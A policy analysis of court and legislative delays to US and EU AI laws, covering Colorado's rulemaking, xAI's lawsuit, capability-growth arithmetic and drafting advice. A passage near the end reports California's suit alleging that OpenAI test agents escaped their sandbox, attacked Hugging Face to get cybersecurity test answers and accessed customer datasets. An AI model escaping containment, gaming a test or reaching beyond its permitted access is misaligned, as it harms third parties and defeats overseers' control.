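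The law may have become narrower still during the rulemaking. It covers only systems that "materially influence" a decision, which excludes those that are a "de minimis", or negligible, factor. In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of "de minimis". Under the first, a factor is negligible only if its effect is trifling. Under the second, it can be negligible if other considerations played a significantly larger role. If a landlord decides mainly on income and references but also looks at an automated tenant score, the law would probably cover the score under the first definition but might not under the second. The revised draft of 6 October used the second definition, and Crenshaw (2026) welcomed that choice on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making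 Technology Act*.

### Where the rules and the case stand

Colorado Attorney General Weiser's office must adopt the rules before 1 January 2027, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. The office released a revised draft about two weeks after its promised date of 23 September and held its public hearing on 26 October. No final rules could be found as of early December. Davis Polk reads the law's effective date as depending on whether the office finishes on time, but the office treats the date as fixed.

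Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups, including technology and banking groups, have asked for more time to comply. Crenshaw asked for at least 12 months after the final rules. Weiser replied that he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw objected that such a statement does not bind anyone later. Weiser's last term ends in January 2027, and his successor could indeed abandon the policy. The court order binds whoever holds the office, so for now it protects companies more firmly than Weiser's promise does.

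The lawsuit's docket, last updated on 16 November, shows only one new entry since April, for a lawyer's withdrawal. xAI had not asked for a preliminary injunction and did not yet need to. It may never ask for one, because the replacement law removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which was the main target of its complaint. It could still argue that the new requirements for notices and explanations compel speech.

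### How much of this did the lawsuit cause?

xAI's lawsuit has probably not delayed Colorado's AI law much so far. The legislature had already postponed the law by five months, more than seven months before xAI sued. The governor's proposal, released 23 days before the suit, already included the new date of 1 January 2027 and the removal of bias audits. The rules were also far off, since Attorney General Weiser's office had not started writing them by late April.

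The suit did, however, guarantee the delay. Legislators had twice failed to agree on a revision, and if they had failed again in May 2026, the original act would have taken effect on 30 June. After Chung's order, the state could not have enforced it even then. That weakened the position of legislators who wanted a strict law, because they could no longer threaten to let the original take effect if the talks failed. The public record does not show whether they gave up more as a result.

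Squire Patton Boggs attributes the rewrite partly to pressure from the Trump administration, which began before xAI sued.

### The executive order and the task force

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 singled out the Colorado act as a law that might force AI models to give false answers. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up the AI Litigation Task Force, which could sue states, for example on the grounds that their AI laws burden interstate commerce or conflict with federal regulations. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome state laws and to make the states that have them ineligible for some federal broadband money, even if no court had found those laws invalid.

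The Justice Department has made two known filings against state AI laws. One is its complaint in Colorado. The other is a statement of interest, which gives the judge the government's opinion without making the government a party. The department filed it in August to support xAI against Minnesota's nudification ban, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). AI Challenge Watch lists only First Amendment claims in that case, so the department had no automatic right to join it under the 1964 act.

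xAI had sued first in both cases, and neither filing concerned a frontier safety law. As of early December 2026, the Justice Department was not known to have started a suit of its own against a state AI law. The department announced another AI task force in November, but *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes the task force's role as coordinating the department's own criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

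The executive order has not stopped states from passing frontier laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois followed in 2026. Colorado gave in and repealed its AI act, but that has not spared it from criticism. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the administration's July proposal aimed at state AI laws still mentioned the old Colorado act, two months after the repeal.

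### When a regulator pauses its own rule

A federal agency can pause its own rule under section 705 without anyone's agreement. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, paused its climate disclosure rule this way. On 6 March 2024 it voted to make public companies report their climate-related risks and to make many larger ones also report their greenhouse gas emissions. Opponents sued immediately in several appeals courts. The Fifth Circuit halted the rule for a week without explanation, until the cases moved to the Eighth Circuit.

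On 4 April the SEC itself paused the rule. It said it still considered the rule lawful but wanted to avoid uncertainty for companies and let the court concentrate on the main dispute. Like Weiser, it avoided a fight over interim relief. The largest companies did not have to file their first reports until early 2026, so the pause seemed to do little harm.

After the presidency changed hands, the SEC voted in March 2025 to stop defending the rule. That September, the Eighth Circuit suspended the case until the agency either reconsidered the rule or resumed defending it. By then the rule was 18 months old, and no court had decided whether it was lawful. If the SEC had opposed a stay in 2024, it might have lost, but it would have had a chance of getting a ruling while it still wanted to defend the rule.

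### The European postponement

The European Union has delayed its AI rules for longer than Colorado has, and without a lawsuit. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including many of the hiring and credit tools that Colorado wanted to regulate. For most of these systems, the duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay in a package of amendments called the digital omnibus, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates. Most high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. AI built into products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, 12 months after its original deadline of 2 August 2027.

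The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. Several member states had also been slow to choose the authorities that would enforce the EU's AI Act. Industry also lobbied hard for a delay. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause.

The postponement did not change the start date for developers of general-purpose AI models, who have had duties under the act since August 2025. Europe therefore delayed its counterpart to the Colorado act but not its counterpart to SB 53. Because the postponement set fixed dates, companies in Europe know when they have to be ready, while nobody in Colorado can say when the court order will end.

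### Months of delay by cause

The table shows how many months American state AI laws had lost to delay by 5 December 2026. Each count starts when the law was first due to apply or when a court halted it, whichever came later, and stops if a court strikes the law down. Besides the laws already discussed, the table includes California's SB 942, which requires large AI providers to label generated content and offer tools to detect it. The legislature postponed that law by seven months in 2025, when no lawsuit against it was pending.

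| Law | Period | What held it up | Months lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 (election deepfakes) | Oct 2024 to Aug 2025 | Preliminary injunction | 11 |
| California SB 942 (content labels) | 1 Jan to 2 Aug 2026 | Legislature | 7 |
| Colorado AI Act | 1 Feb to 30 June 2026 | Legislature | 5 |
| Colorado AI Act and its replacement | Since 30 June 2026 | Legislature and stipulated stay together | 5 so far |
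| Minnesota HF 1606 (nudification) | Since 2 Oct 2026 | Injunction pending appeal | 2 so far |

Of these 30 months, court rulings account for 13 (43 percent) and legislatures acting alone for 12 (40 percent). During the other five, either the new effective date or the stipulated stay would have been enough to prevent enforcement in Colorado. The stay has not yet caused any delay by itself, but from 1 January 2027 it will be the only obstacle to enforcing the replacement law.

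The split depends heavily on which laws are included because there are so few, and a fuller search would probably find more postponements. But both laws that courts halted restrict fake images or videos. The laws on how companies label or use AI were delayed by a total of 17 months, none of it because a judge had ruled against a law. Including Europe's high-risk duties would add four months to the legislative total so far, and 16 by the end of 2027.

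Counting months also understates Colorado's loss. The table lists ten months of delay for the Colorado AI Act and its replacement, but the duties the legislature repealed will not take effect when the delay ends.

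## What months of delay cost when AI capabilities grow quickly

A rough forecast of how long the courts will hold up a new rule needs three numbers:

expected delay = chance of a challenge × chance of a block × length of the block

The table works this out for a low case and a high case.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a challenge | 21%, the rate for all major federal rules | 76%, the rate for the EPA's major rules |
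| Chance of a block | 22%, the D.C. Circuit's rate for requests to stay EPA rules | 94%, trial judges' rate for state laws on minors and technology |
| Length of the block | 8.5 months, the average of four blocks that courts lifted | 30 months, the run of two injunctions against California's Design Code |
| Expected delay | 0.4 months, or 12 days | 21 months |

All six inputs are measured, but none on a frontier AI law, so applying them to one is an assumption. The two lengths are the weakest inputs because one comes from four hand-picked cases and the other from a single case. The sums also assume that a judge blocks the rule on the day it should take effect, and they leave out postponements and agreed pauses like Colorado's.

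The two results differ by a factor of more than 50, so the type of rule matters. An age limit for chatbots is probably near the high case. SB 53 looks closer to the low case because it has been in force for eleven months without a known suit. The expected loss is also smaller if an injunction protects only the company that sued. If that company does 28 percent of all frontier training, the 21 months in the high case are equivalent to about six months for the whole industry.

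The 12-day delay is an average. In the low case, a rule has a 95 percent chance of no delay and a 5 percent chance of an 8.5-month delay. Because AI capabilities compound, one long delay does more damage than several short ones that add up to the same time.

### From months to capability

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert takes to do it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to the human expert's time, not to how long the model can work alone, and AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

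In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days over the whole period it had measured, and every 131 days since 2023. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The table below uses all three rates.

The table uses 2.5 months as the gap between major releases. Anthropic took that long to follow Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). OpenAI has moved at a similar pace. METR's page lists a measurement of GPT-5 in August 2025 and of GPT-5.4 in April 2026, which is four new version numbers in eight months.

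| Length of block | Growth in time horizon, slower trend | Growth in time horizon, faster trend | Cost of a given score afterwards | New releases by one company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months (Texas's app store law) | 1.7× | 2.2× | 1/3 | 2 |
| 8.5 months (low case) | 2.5× | 3.9× | 1/6 | 3 |
| 13 months (one argued appeal) | 4× | 8× | 1/16 | 5 |
| 30 months (high case) | 25× | 126× | 1/600 | 12 |

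In February 2026, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. If a court had blocked a rule that month and an appeal had taken 13 months, then on the faster trend models would have a horizon of nearly 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, by the time the rule came back into force.

The last row shows that converting the expected delay into growth understates the average growth. On the faster trend, the horizon grows about 32-fold over the expected delay of 21 months. But the high case combines a 71 percent chance of 126-fold growth with a 29 percent chance of no delay, which averages about 90-fold.

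The estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than the estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including the attempts at which people had failed. The doubling time changed by at most 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the horizon of Opus 4.6. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

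Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so future growth may be somewhat slower than the 131-day figure implies. On the other hand, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and if the central estimates are right, the step to Opus 4.6 was much faster than either trend.

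Estimates of how fast costs fall vary far more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists earlier findings ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Zhu built a price index from 21,024 posted prices and found that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year. At that rate, the cost would fall about sixfold during a 30-month block, not 600-fold. Buyers' cost per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models generate much more text to work through a problem.

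Zhu's index tracks the whole market, while Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score. Zhu's figures are probably the better guide for most businesses, but Roodman's may be better for a safety rule, since someone who wants to misuse AI needs only one cheap model that is good enough.

### Thresholds that go out of date

Many AI laws use numerical thresholds to decide whom they cover. California's SB 53 applies to developers whose models took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Its predecessor, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also required a training cost of more than $100 million. Legislators choose such thresholds because they are easier to check than how dangerous a model is, but the level of danger they correspond to changes every year.

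Delay is a problem partly because the computation needed to train a model with a given capability falls over time. Epoch AI's 13-fold figure does not apply directly here because it describes the cost of running models, not training them. If the training computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then after a 30-month block a developer could match a model that once took 10^26 operations with about 6 × 10^24, a sixteenth of the threshold. When the law came back into force, it would not cover that model, even though it was written for models that capable.

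The largest developers are meanwhile using far more computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts annual growth in computing spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so training budgets may have grown at a different rate. But if the biggest training runs also grew fourfold a year, they would be 32 times as large after 30 months. A threshold that originally covered only the biggest runs would then be 3 percent of their size, and could cover many companies not considered frontier developers.

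The same threshold can become too high for a law aimed at dangerous abilities and too low for one aimed at the few leading companies. When a court lifts an injunction, the old threshold takes effect with the rest of the law.

Compute thresholds can become outdated even without court delays. SB 53 took effect on schedule, but its threshold of 10^26 operations was already 26 months old, since President Biden's executive order on AI had used it for reporting in October 2023. A threshold ages just as fast while officials enforce it, but they learn which models it misses, which is much harder to learn while the law is blocked.

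### When the damage outlasts the block

If a court blocks a requirement to publish a safety framework, and the block lasts 13 months, the public gets the framework 13 months late, but it is probably as good as it would have been, or better. If the blocked requirement is to report on each new model, a company would release five models in that time at the pace in the table, and nobody would ever see reports on them unless the law required the company to report on them later.

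The release of a model's weights is the clearest example of how delay can cause permanent harm. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and remove its safeguards. If a court blocks a rule that requires tests before release, and a company publishes an unsafe model's weights in the meantime, the state can't recall the copies even if it later wins the case.

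Even if the leading companies keep their weights private, delay gives others time to catch up. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. If a court blocked a rule for 13 months, an ability that only a few companies had at the start would probably be available on home computers by the time the block ended. A rule that relied on supervising those companies would then take effect too late to control that ability, though it could still cover newer ones.

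Incidents do permanent damage too, but an incident can be attributed to the court's delay only if the rule was likely to prevent it or to reveal a warning sign that someone would have acted on. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each month of a serious incident that the rule would have prevented. The risk of such an incident is then 5 percent during a five-month block, 12 percent during a 13-month block and 26 percent during a 30-month block. These figures assume a constant monthly risk, which is doubtful while capabilities are growing.

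### Two ways to be wrong

Posner's inequality compares the expected costs of two mistakes, blocking a lawful rule and enforcing an unlawful one. Fast progress changes both costs.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that in the first month of a case, blocking a valid law would do as much harm as enforcing an invalid one. The law requires reports, so the company's monthly cost stays the same, while the risk to the public doubles each year as models improve. Over five months, wrongly blocking the law does 1.2 times as much total harm as wrongly enforcing it. The ratio rises to 1.5 over 13 months and 2.7 over 30 months.

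A judge who gives the company a 70 percent chance of winning should leave the law in force only if that ratio is above 2.3. The ratio reaches 2.3 at about 26 months, so the judge should block the law if the case will last 13 months but not if it will last 30. When the risk is growing, judges can hardly weigh the harms properly without predicting how long the case will take, though the *Winter* test does not require them to.

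Fast progress can also favor the company. Suppose the law makes it wait 30 days before each release. If its models stay current for a year, it loses about 8 percent of that time. If a better model arrives after 2.5 months, it loses about 40 percent. Customers also wait longer for improvements, some of which may make their systems safer. If the company's losses and the risk both double every year, the ratio stays at one and the judge should block the law however long the case lasts.

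When technology changes quickly, it is also harder to correct the mistake of letting an invalid rule take effect or blocking a valid one. A small developer that gives up on a product because of an invalid rule may no longer have a market for it by the time it wins in court. If a state wins after 30 months, its law may be valid but no longer fit the models on sale.

### Reasons to think delay costs less

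Converting months of delay into capability gains doesn't measure how quickly AI changes the world outside the laboratory. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects. A hospital, for example, cannot reorganize every time a new model comes out. Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar argument earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which says adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention. On this view, an eightfold increase in time horizon during a 13-month block might only modestly increase AI's effects on people.

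Evidence from inside the AI companies supports part of this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based projections with OpenAI and Google data on their own staff's use of AI. For 1 September 2026, the projected task horizon was 26.7 hours at an 80 percent success rate, while OpenAI's data implied about 12 minutes and Google's about nine. OpenAI's figure had also grown much more slowly since June than projected. Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, and much of it has no clear test of success.

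Kapoor and colleagues make the same distinction and see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They had frontier agents write research papers, and expert reviewers rejected the papers.

However, checkable tasks may be the ones that matter for the rules most concerned with catastrophe. Hacking is closer to a benchmark than to running a hospital, because a break-in either works or does not. One capable user can also do harm by hacking, without wide adoption. A developer can even cause harm while testing a model that no customer has used, as happened at OpenAI in July. The argument from slow adoption is therefore much stronger for laws like Colorado's, which govern how employers and landlords use AI, than for laws on how developers test and secure their models.

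Kapoor and colleagues also write that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time to shape technology’s impacts". An injunction against an AI law does roughly the opposite, because companies carry on while the institutions that were supposed to adapt have to wait.

Delay can also improve a rule if someone uses the time to rewrite it. The FDA's second set of cigarette warnings survived a First Amendment challenge like the one that defeated its first set. If Europe had enforced its duties for high-risk AI systems before the technical standards were ready, companies might have produced a lot of paperwork without making their systems much safer. An injunction gives a legislature a reason to rewrite the rule, but it also gives opponents a reason to resist a new version, because the rule is already blocked.

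Some companies follow a rule before they have to, which reduces the loss further. If firms that do 70 percent of frontier training would follow a blocked rule anyway, a 13-month block loses about as much compliance as a four-month block would if no firm complied voluntarily. Even xAI posted a limited training-data disclosure two days before California's law took effect. But voluntary compliance helps least with the companies most likely to sue, and a company can stop complying whenever it becomes inconvenient.

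### How court delay compares with the time legislatures take

American legislatures have so far held up AI rules for longer than courts have, mostly by choosing late effective dates.

| Law | Months from signing to the original effective date |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 3 |
| Minnesota HF 1606 (nudification) | 3 |
| New York RAISE Act | 12 |
| California AB 2013 (training data) | 15 |
| Colorado AI Act | 20 |

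The delays average almost 11 months and total 53 months, about four times the 13 months that state AI laws have lost to court rulings. On the faster trend, the time horizon would grow about sevenfold between the RAISE Act's signing and its effective date. That is nearly as much as it would grow during a 13-month appeal, and the wait was certain from the start.

Passing a law can take even longer. A California senator introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. A later bill, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and most of its duties for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, more than six and a half years later.

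The effect of a month's delay depends on its cause. A lead period has a known end date, and companies can use it to hire staff and set up reporting. A company that has won an injunction has little reason to prepare, and it may need another lead period when the injunction ends, as the cigarette makers did. Time spent drafting can also make a law clearer and easier to defend. Still, a legislature that worries about losing a year in court should also worry about adding a year of delay itself.

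### What still binds companies, and California's suit against OpenAI

When a court blocks one law, the others remain in force. If a judge halted SB 53, the same developers would still have duties under the EU's AI Act, and from 2027 under the laws of New York and Illinois. Minnesota's ban on nudification tools is on hold, but the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 still makes it a crime to publish fake nude images of someone without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The hold suspends the duty on the tool's maker, which applies before an image exists.

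Much older laws on fraud, negligence, hacking and unfair business practices also apply to AI. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI under two of them over a July attack on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days.

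The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from the models for testing, kept the models in an environment they could escape from, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that they had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure testing and constant oversight.

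OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had bypassed the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet. It said it was isolating its tests better and adding monitoring, and that the attack had not affected customer data or its products. Hugging Face found that the agents had been trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

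California's claims rest on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. The state did not bring a separate claim under SB 53, although that law had been in force for more than six months when the attack happened. The incidents that companies must report under SB 53 mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, so an attack on a few datasets might not have qualified. Older, general laws can sometimes cover incidents that a safety law in force does not.

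Old laws are also harder to block in advance. A court would be unlikely to halt the whole Unfair Competition Law, because it has applied to every business in California for decades and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. OpenAI can contest the particular claims, but the law stays in force while it does. The orders California wants would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger, which goes further than SB 53's requirement to publish a framework and follow it.

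The state acted late and with incomplete information. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the attorney general started investigating after the attack, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued about four months after the agents broke in. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The attorney general also accuses the company of refusing to give details and of answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. A working duty to report such incidents could have given the state that information without a subpoena, perhaps before July.

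The penalties may not deter a large company either. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the combined total would be $400,000. California courts can also count violations by the number of people a company misled, which could make the total far larger. But a company deciding how carefully to run its next test cannot know which method a judge will choose.

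## Writing a rule that is less likely to be blocked

A legislature cannot stop a company from suing, but it can make the suit harder to win. Most drafting choices lower the challenger's likelihood of success. Some reduce the irreparable harm the challenger can claim, and others limit how much of the law a judge halts. Almost all of them have drawbacks, usually less information for the public or more delay.

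The third column of the table separates advice that court rulings support from advice that rests on lawyers' judgment.

| Choice | What it mainly affects | Support | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts instead of opinions about risk | Likelihood of success | Rulings, fairly consistent | The developer's own judgment |
| Confidential reports to a regulator | Likelihood of success; irreparable harm | Rulings that point both ways | Outside scrutiny |
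| Duties on conduct instead of limits on outputs | Likelihood of success | Rulings on other technologies, none on frontier AI | Direct control over harmful outputs |
| Precise definitions | Likelihood of success | Rulings | Flexibility as technology changes |
| Trade-secret protection | Likelihood of success; irreparable harm | Rulings on other industries | Some of the most useful details |
| Findings and a full record | Likelihood of success; public interest | Rulings | Months of preparation |
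| Severability clause | How much of the law a judge halts | Rulings, with limits | Very little |
| Cure period | Irreparable harm | Mostly lawyers' judgment | Punishment for a first violation |
| Moderate penalties | Irreparable harm | One old ruling, otherwise judgment | Deterrence |
| Long lead time | Irreparable harm | Rulings that point both ways | Months of protection |
| Staggered dates | Irreparable harm; how much of the law takes effect | One recent example | Early use of the contested duties |

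### Facts, opinions and who reads them

The best recent evidence on disclosure comes from California's two climate-reporting laws. SB 253 makes companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 makes companies with more than $500 million publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years. The Ninth Circuit halted SB 261 during the appeal and decided the case on 9 November 2026.

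Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that, under the ruling, California may require companies to report emissions from sources they own or control (Scope 1) and from the energy they buy (Scope 2). The First Amendment probably bars the state from requiring the risk reports or the reporting of Scope 3 emissions, which come from suppliers, customers and other sources outside the company's control.

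FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument* reports that the judges at the January argument looked for a line between standardized facts and narratives that depend on judgment. The result roughly fits that line. But Scope 3 emissions are also numbers, which a company has to estimate from what other businesses do, so a drafter can't make a disclosure safe just by asking for a figure. By analogy, a model's score on a hacking test resembles Scope 1, while a forecast of how strangers will misuse the model is closer to Scope 3 or a climate-risk report.

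If a law requires developers to disclose only facts, the public doesn't learn whether a developer thinks its safeguards are good enough, and the developer usually knows its model best. The state can partly replace that opinion with its own. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they had raised reached charities. The Court suggested that the state could itself publish the financial forms that fundraisers file. A state that collects test results can likewise publish its own assessment of the danger without requiring the developer to give one, but it needs staff who can judge the results.

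Confidential reporting removes most of the trade-secret problem, and therefore much of the argument that compliance would cause permanent harm. Sokhansanj calls reports to regulators and limits on public release a "safety valve" but warns that they may undercut transparency.

Still, a court blocked the risk assessments required by California's Design Code even though they were confidential. California also required charities to report their main donors to the attorney general in confidence, and the Supreme Court struck that rule down in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). The state had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms online and could show little evidence that it had used them to start investigations. The claim was about freedom of association, so the case is not a direct precedent for AI reports. But a state that collects reports should be able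 to say who will read them, how it will use them and how it will keep them secure.

### Conduct, outputs and definitions

Minnesota's nudification ban applies to toolmakers but defines a violation by what their tools produce, which lets xAI argue that the ban restricts speech. A duty to test an image generator's safeguards and fix the failures would be easier to defend. But a company could meet that duty while its generator still produced some fake nude images, so for the women who testified in Minnesota, the duty might be a poor substitute for the ban.

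The closest evidence on testing and security duties is the March 2026 ruling on the Design Code, which lifted the block on the privacy defaults and location limits but left the risk assessments blocked. The unblocked duties govern what a service does, but the ruling also depended on gaps in NetChoice's evidence.

A conduct duty can weaken the state's argument on irreparable harm, because running tests and hiring outside evaluators costs far more than filling in a form. Choosing a conduct duty therefore helps a state most where courts do not treat unrecoverable compliance costs as irreparable harm.

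Precise definitions help against vagueness claims, though they need not be perfect. xAI's complaint about the undefined word "dataset" failed partly because xAI had used the word freely itself. Numbers are clearer than adjectives, but they are easier to design around and go out of date faster. SB 53 deals with this by having California's Department of Technology recommend updates to the main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, though the legislature still has to pass any change.

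### Secrets, penalties and cure periods

A law can protect trade secrets by letting companies redact them from published documents. To prevent abuse, the law can require companies to explain each redaction and keep the full text for inspection. The public may still lose the most important details, such as how a safeguard works. A promise of confidentiality also limits future legislatures, because under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* a company may have a takings claim if the state later breaks that promise.

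*Ex parte Young*, the case that lets companies sue state officials, was partly about penalties. Minnesota had cut railroad rates and backed the cuts with enormous fines and possible imprisonment. The Supreme Court held that the penalties were unconstitutional because no company could risk breaking the law to test it in court. Modern judges rarely strike down penalties on that ground, but a huge penalty still gives a challenger an easy way to show urgent harm, as xAI tried to do with its $50 billion example. But lower penalties deter less. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's sales for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a negligible share for the largest developers.

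A cure period gives a company time to correct a violation before the state can punish it. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*, Colorado's replacement AI law allows 60 days, but only during the law's first three years. In principle, a cure period makes the threat of penalties less immediate, but no known ruling on an AI law has relied on one. A company can still claim that the law compels its speech from the first day. A cure period also doesn't help with a mistake that nobody can correct, such as releasing the weights of a dangerous model.

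Drafters should be careful about which duties they attach a cure period to. The Design Code offered 90 days to businesses that had substantially complied with its risk-assessment duties. When the Ninth Circuit kept those duties blocked in August 2024, it also kept the cure period blocked.

### Findings, the record and *Ohio v. EPA*

Courts give some weight to a legislature's predictions if evidence supports them. In 1992 Congress made cable companies carry local broadcast stations because it feared that many stations would otherwise fail. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court was not satisfied with the evidence and sent the case back. The Court upheld the law in 1997, by five votes to four, after 18 months of further fact-finding.

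The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Under strict scrutiny, the state had to show that the games actually harm children, but its psychological studies showed mainly a correlation. No state can prove that an AI catastrophe would have happened without its law, so the legislative record matters most under intermediate scrutiny, where courts give predictions more weight. Test results, near misses and incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face would make better findings than general statements of concern.

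A federal agency must also respond to significant public comments on its proposal. In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court temporarily blocked enforcement of an EPA rule against the challengers because the agency had likely failed to respond adequately to one concern raised in the comments.

The EPA wanted 23 states to reduce pollution that drifts across their borders and forms ozone. To decide how much each state should do, it looked for the point where more spending would bring little further improvement. During the comment period, industry and state officials warned that courts might exempt some states. One coalition wrote that the EPA would then need to repeat its modeling. The EPA responded by adding a severability clause so that the plan would continue for the remaining states, but it did not explain why the same pollution limits would still make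 sense for a smaller group.

Courts then forced the EPA to drop 12 of the 23 states, and those 12 accounted for over 70 percent of the emissions that the plan covered. Several of the remaining states asked for a stay. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for five justices that both sides had strong arguments about harm, so the stay depended on who would probably win the case. He concluded that the challengers probably would, because the EPA had not explained itself. "Awareness is not itself an explanation," he wrote of the severability clause. The EPA published a fuller explanation after the argument, but the Clean Air Act did not let the Court consider it.

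Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting for four justices, thought that nobody had really raised the problem and that the EPA's method, which used national data for each industry, did not depend on how many states took part. *Every Court Everywhere All at Once* (2025), an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, agrees with her on the first point. It traces the objection mainly to one sentence in a 40-page letter, one of more than 112,000 comments. The EPA's explanation came late but was simple. It had calculated each state's obligations separately, so they would be the same with two states or twenty. By the EPA's own estimate, the plan would have prevented up to 1,300 premature deaths in 2026.

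The essay suggests four ways to respond to such a comment. The agency can explain why each part works alone, concede that some parts do not, write a fallback that adjusts the rule if a court removes something, or explain why it is leaving the question until a court strikes a part down. Analyzing every combination of provisions is impractical, since a rule with ten provisions has over 1,000. For a federal AI rule, the first option would usually take little work. An agency could explain, for example, that incident reports are useful whether or not developers also publish safety frameworks. According to the essay, the last option would probably be lawful but risky, because by the time of the lawsuit a new administration may not want to save the rest of the rule.

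*Ohio* does not apply to state statutes, because legislatures do not have to answer comments. A severability clause is still worth including in a statute because it shows that the legislature would have wanted the rest of the law to stand if a court blocked part of it. Courts consider this when deciding how much of a law to halt. The remaining duties must also work on their own, which no clause can guarantee.

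### When the duties should start

An emergency court order is more likely when a law takes effect immediately. California's election deepfake law, AB 2839, took effect on the day the governor signed it, and a judge blocked nearly all of it 15 days later.

A long lead time can keep a court from blocking even a legally doubtful rule. In October 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to halt an EPA rule on greenhouse gases from power plants. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Gorsuch, thought the challengers had a strong likelihood of success on at least some claims. But he thought they were unlikely to suffer irreparable harm before the D.C. Circuit ruled, because they did not have to start compliance work until June 2025. Both justices had voted for the stay in *Ohio* less than four months earlier.

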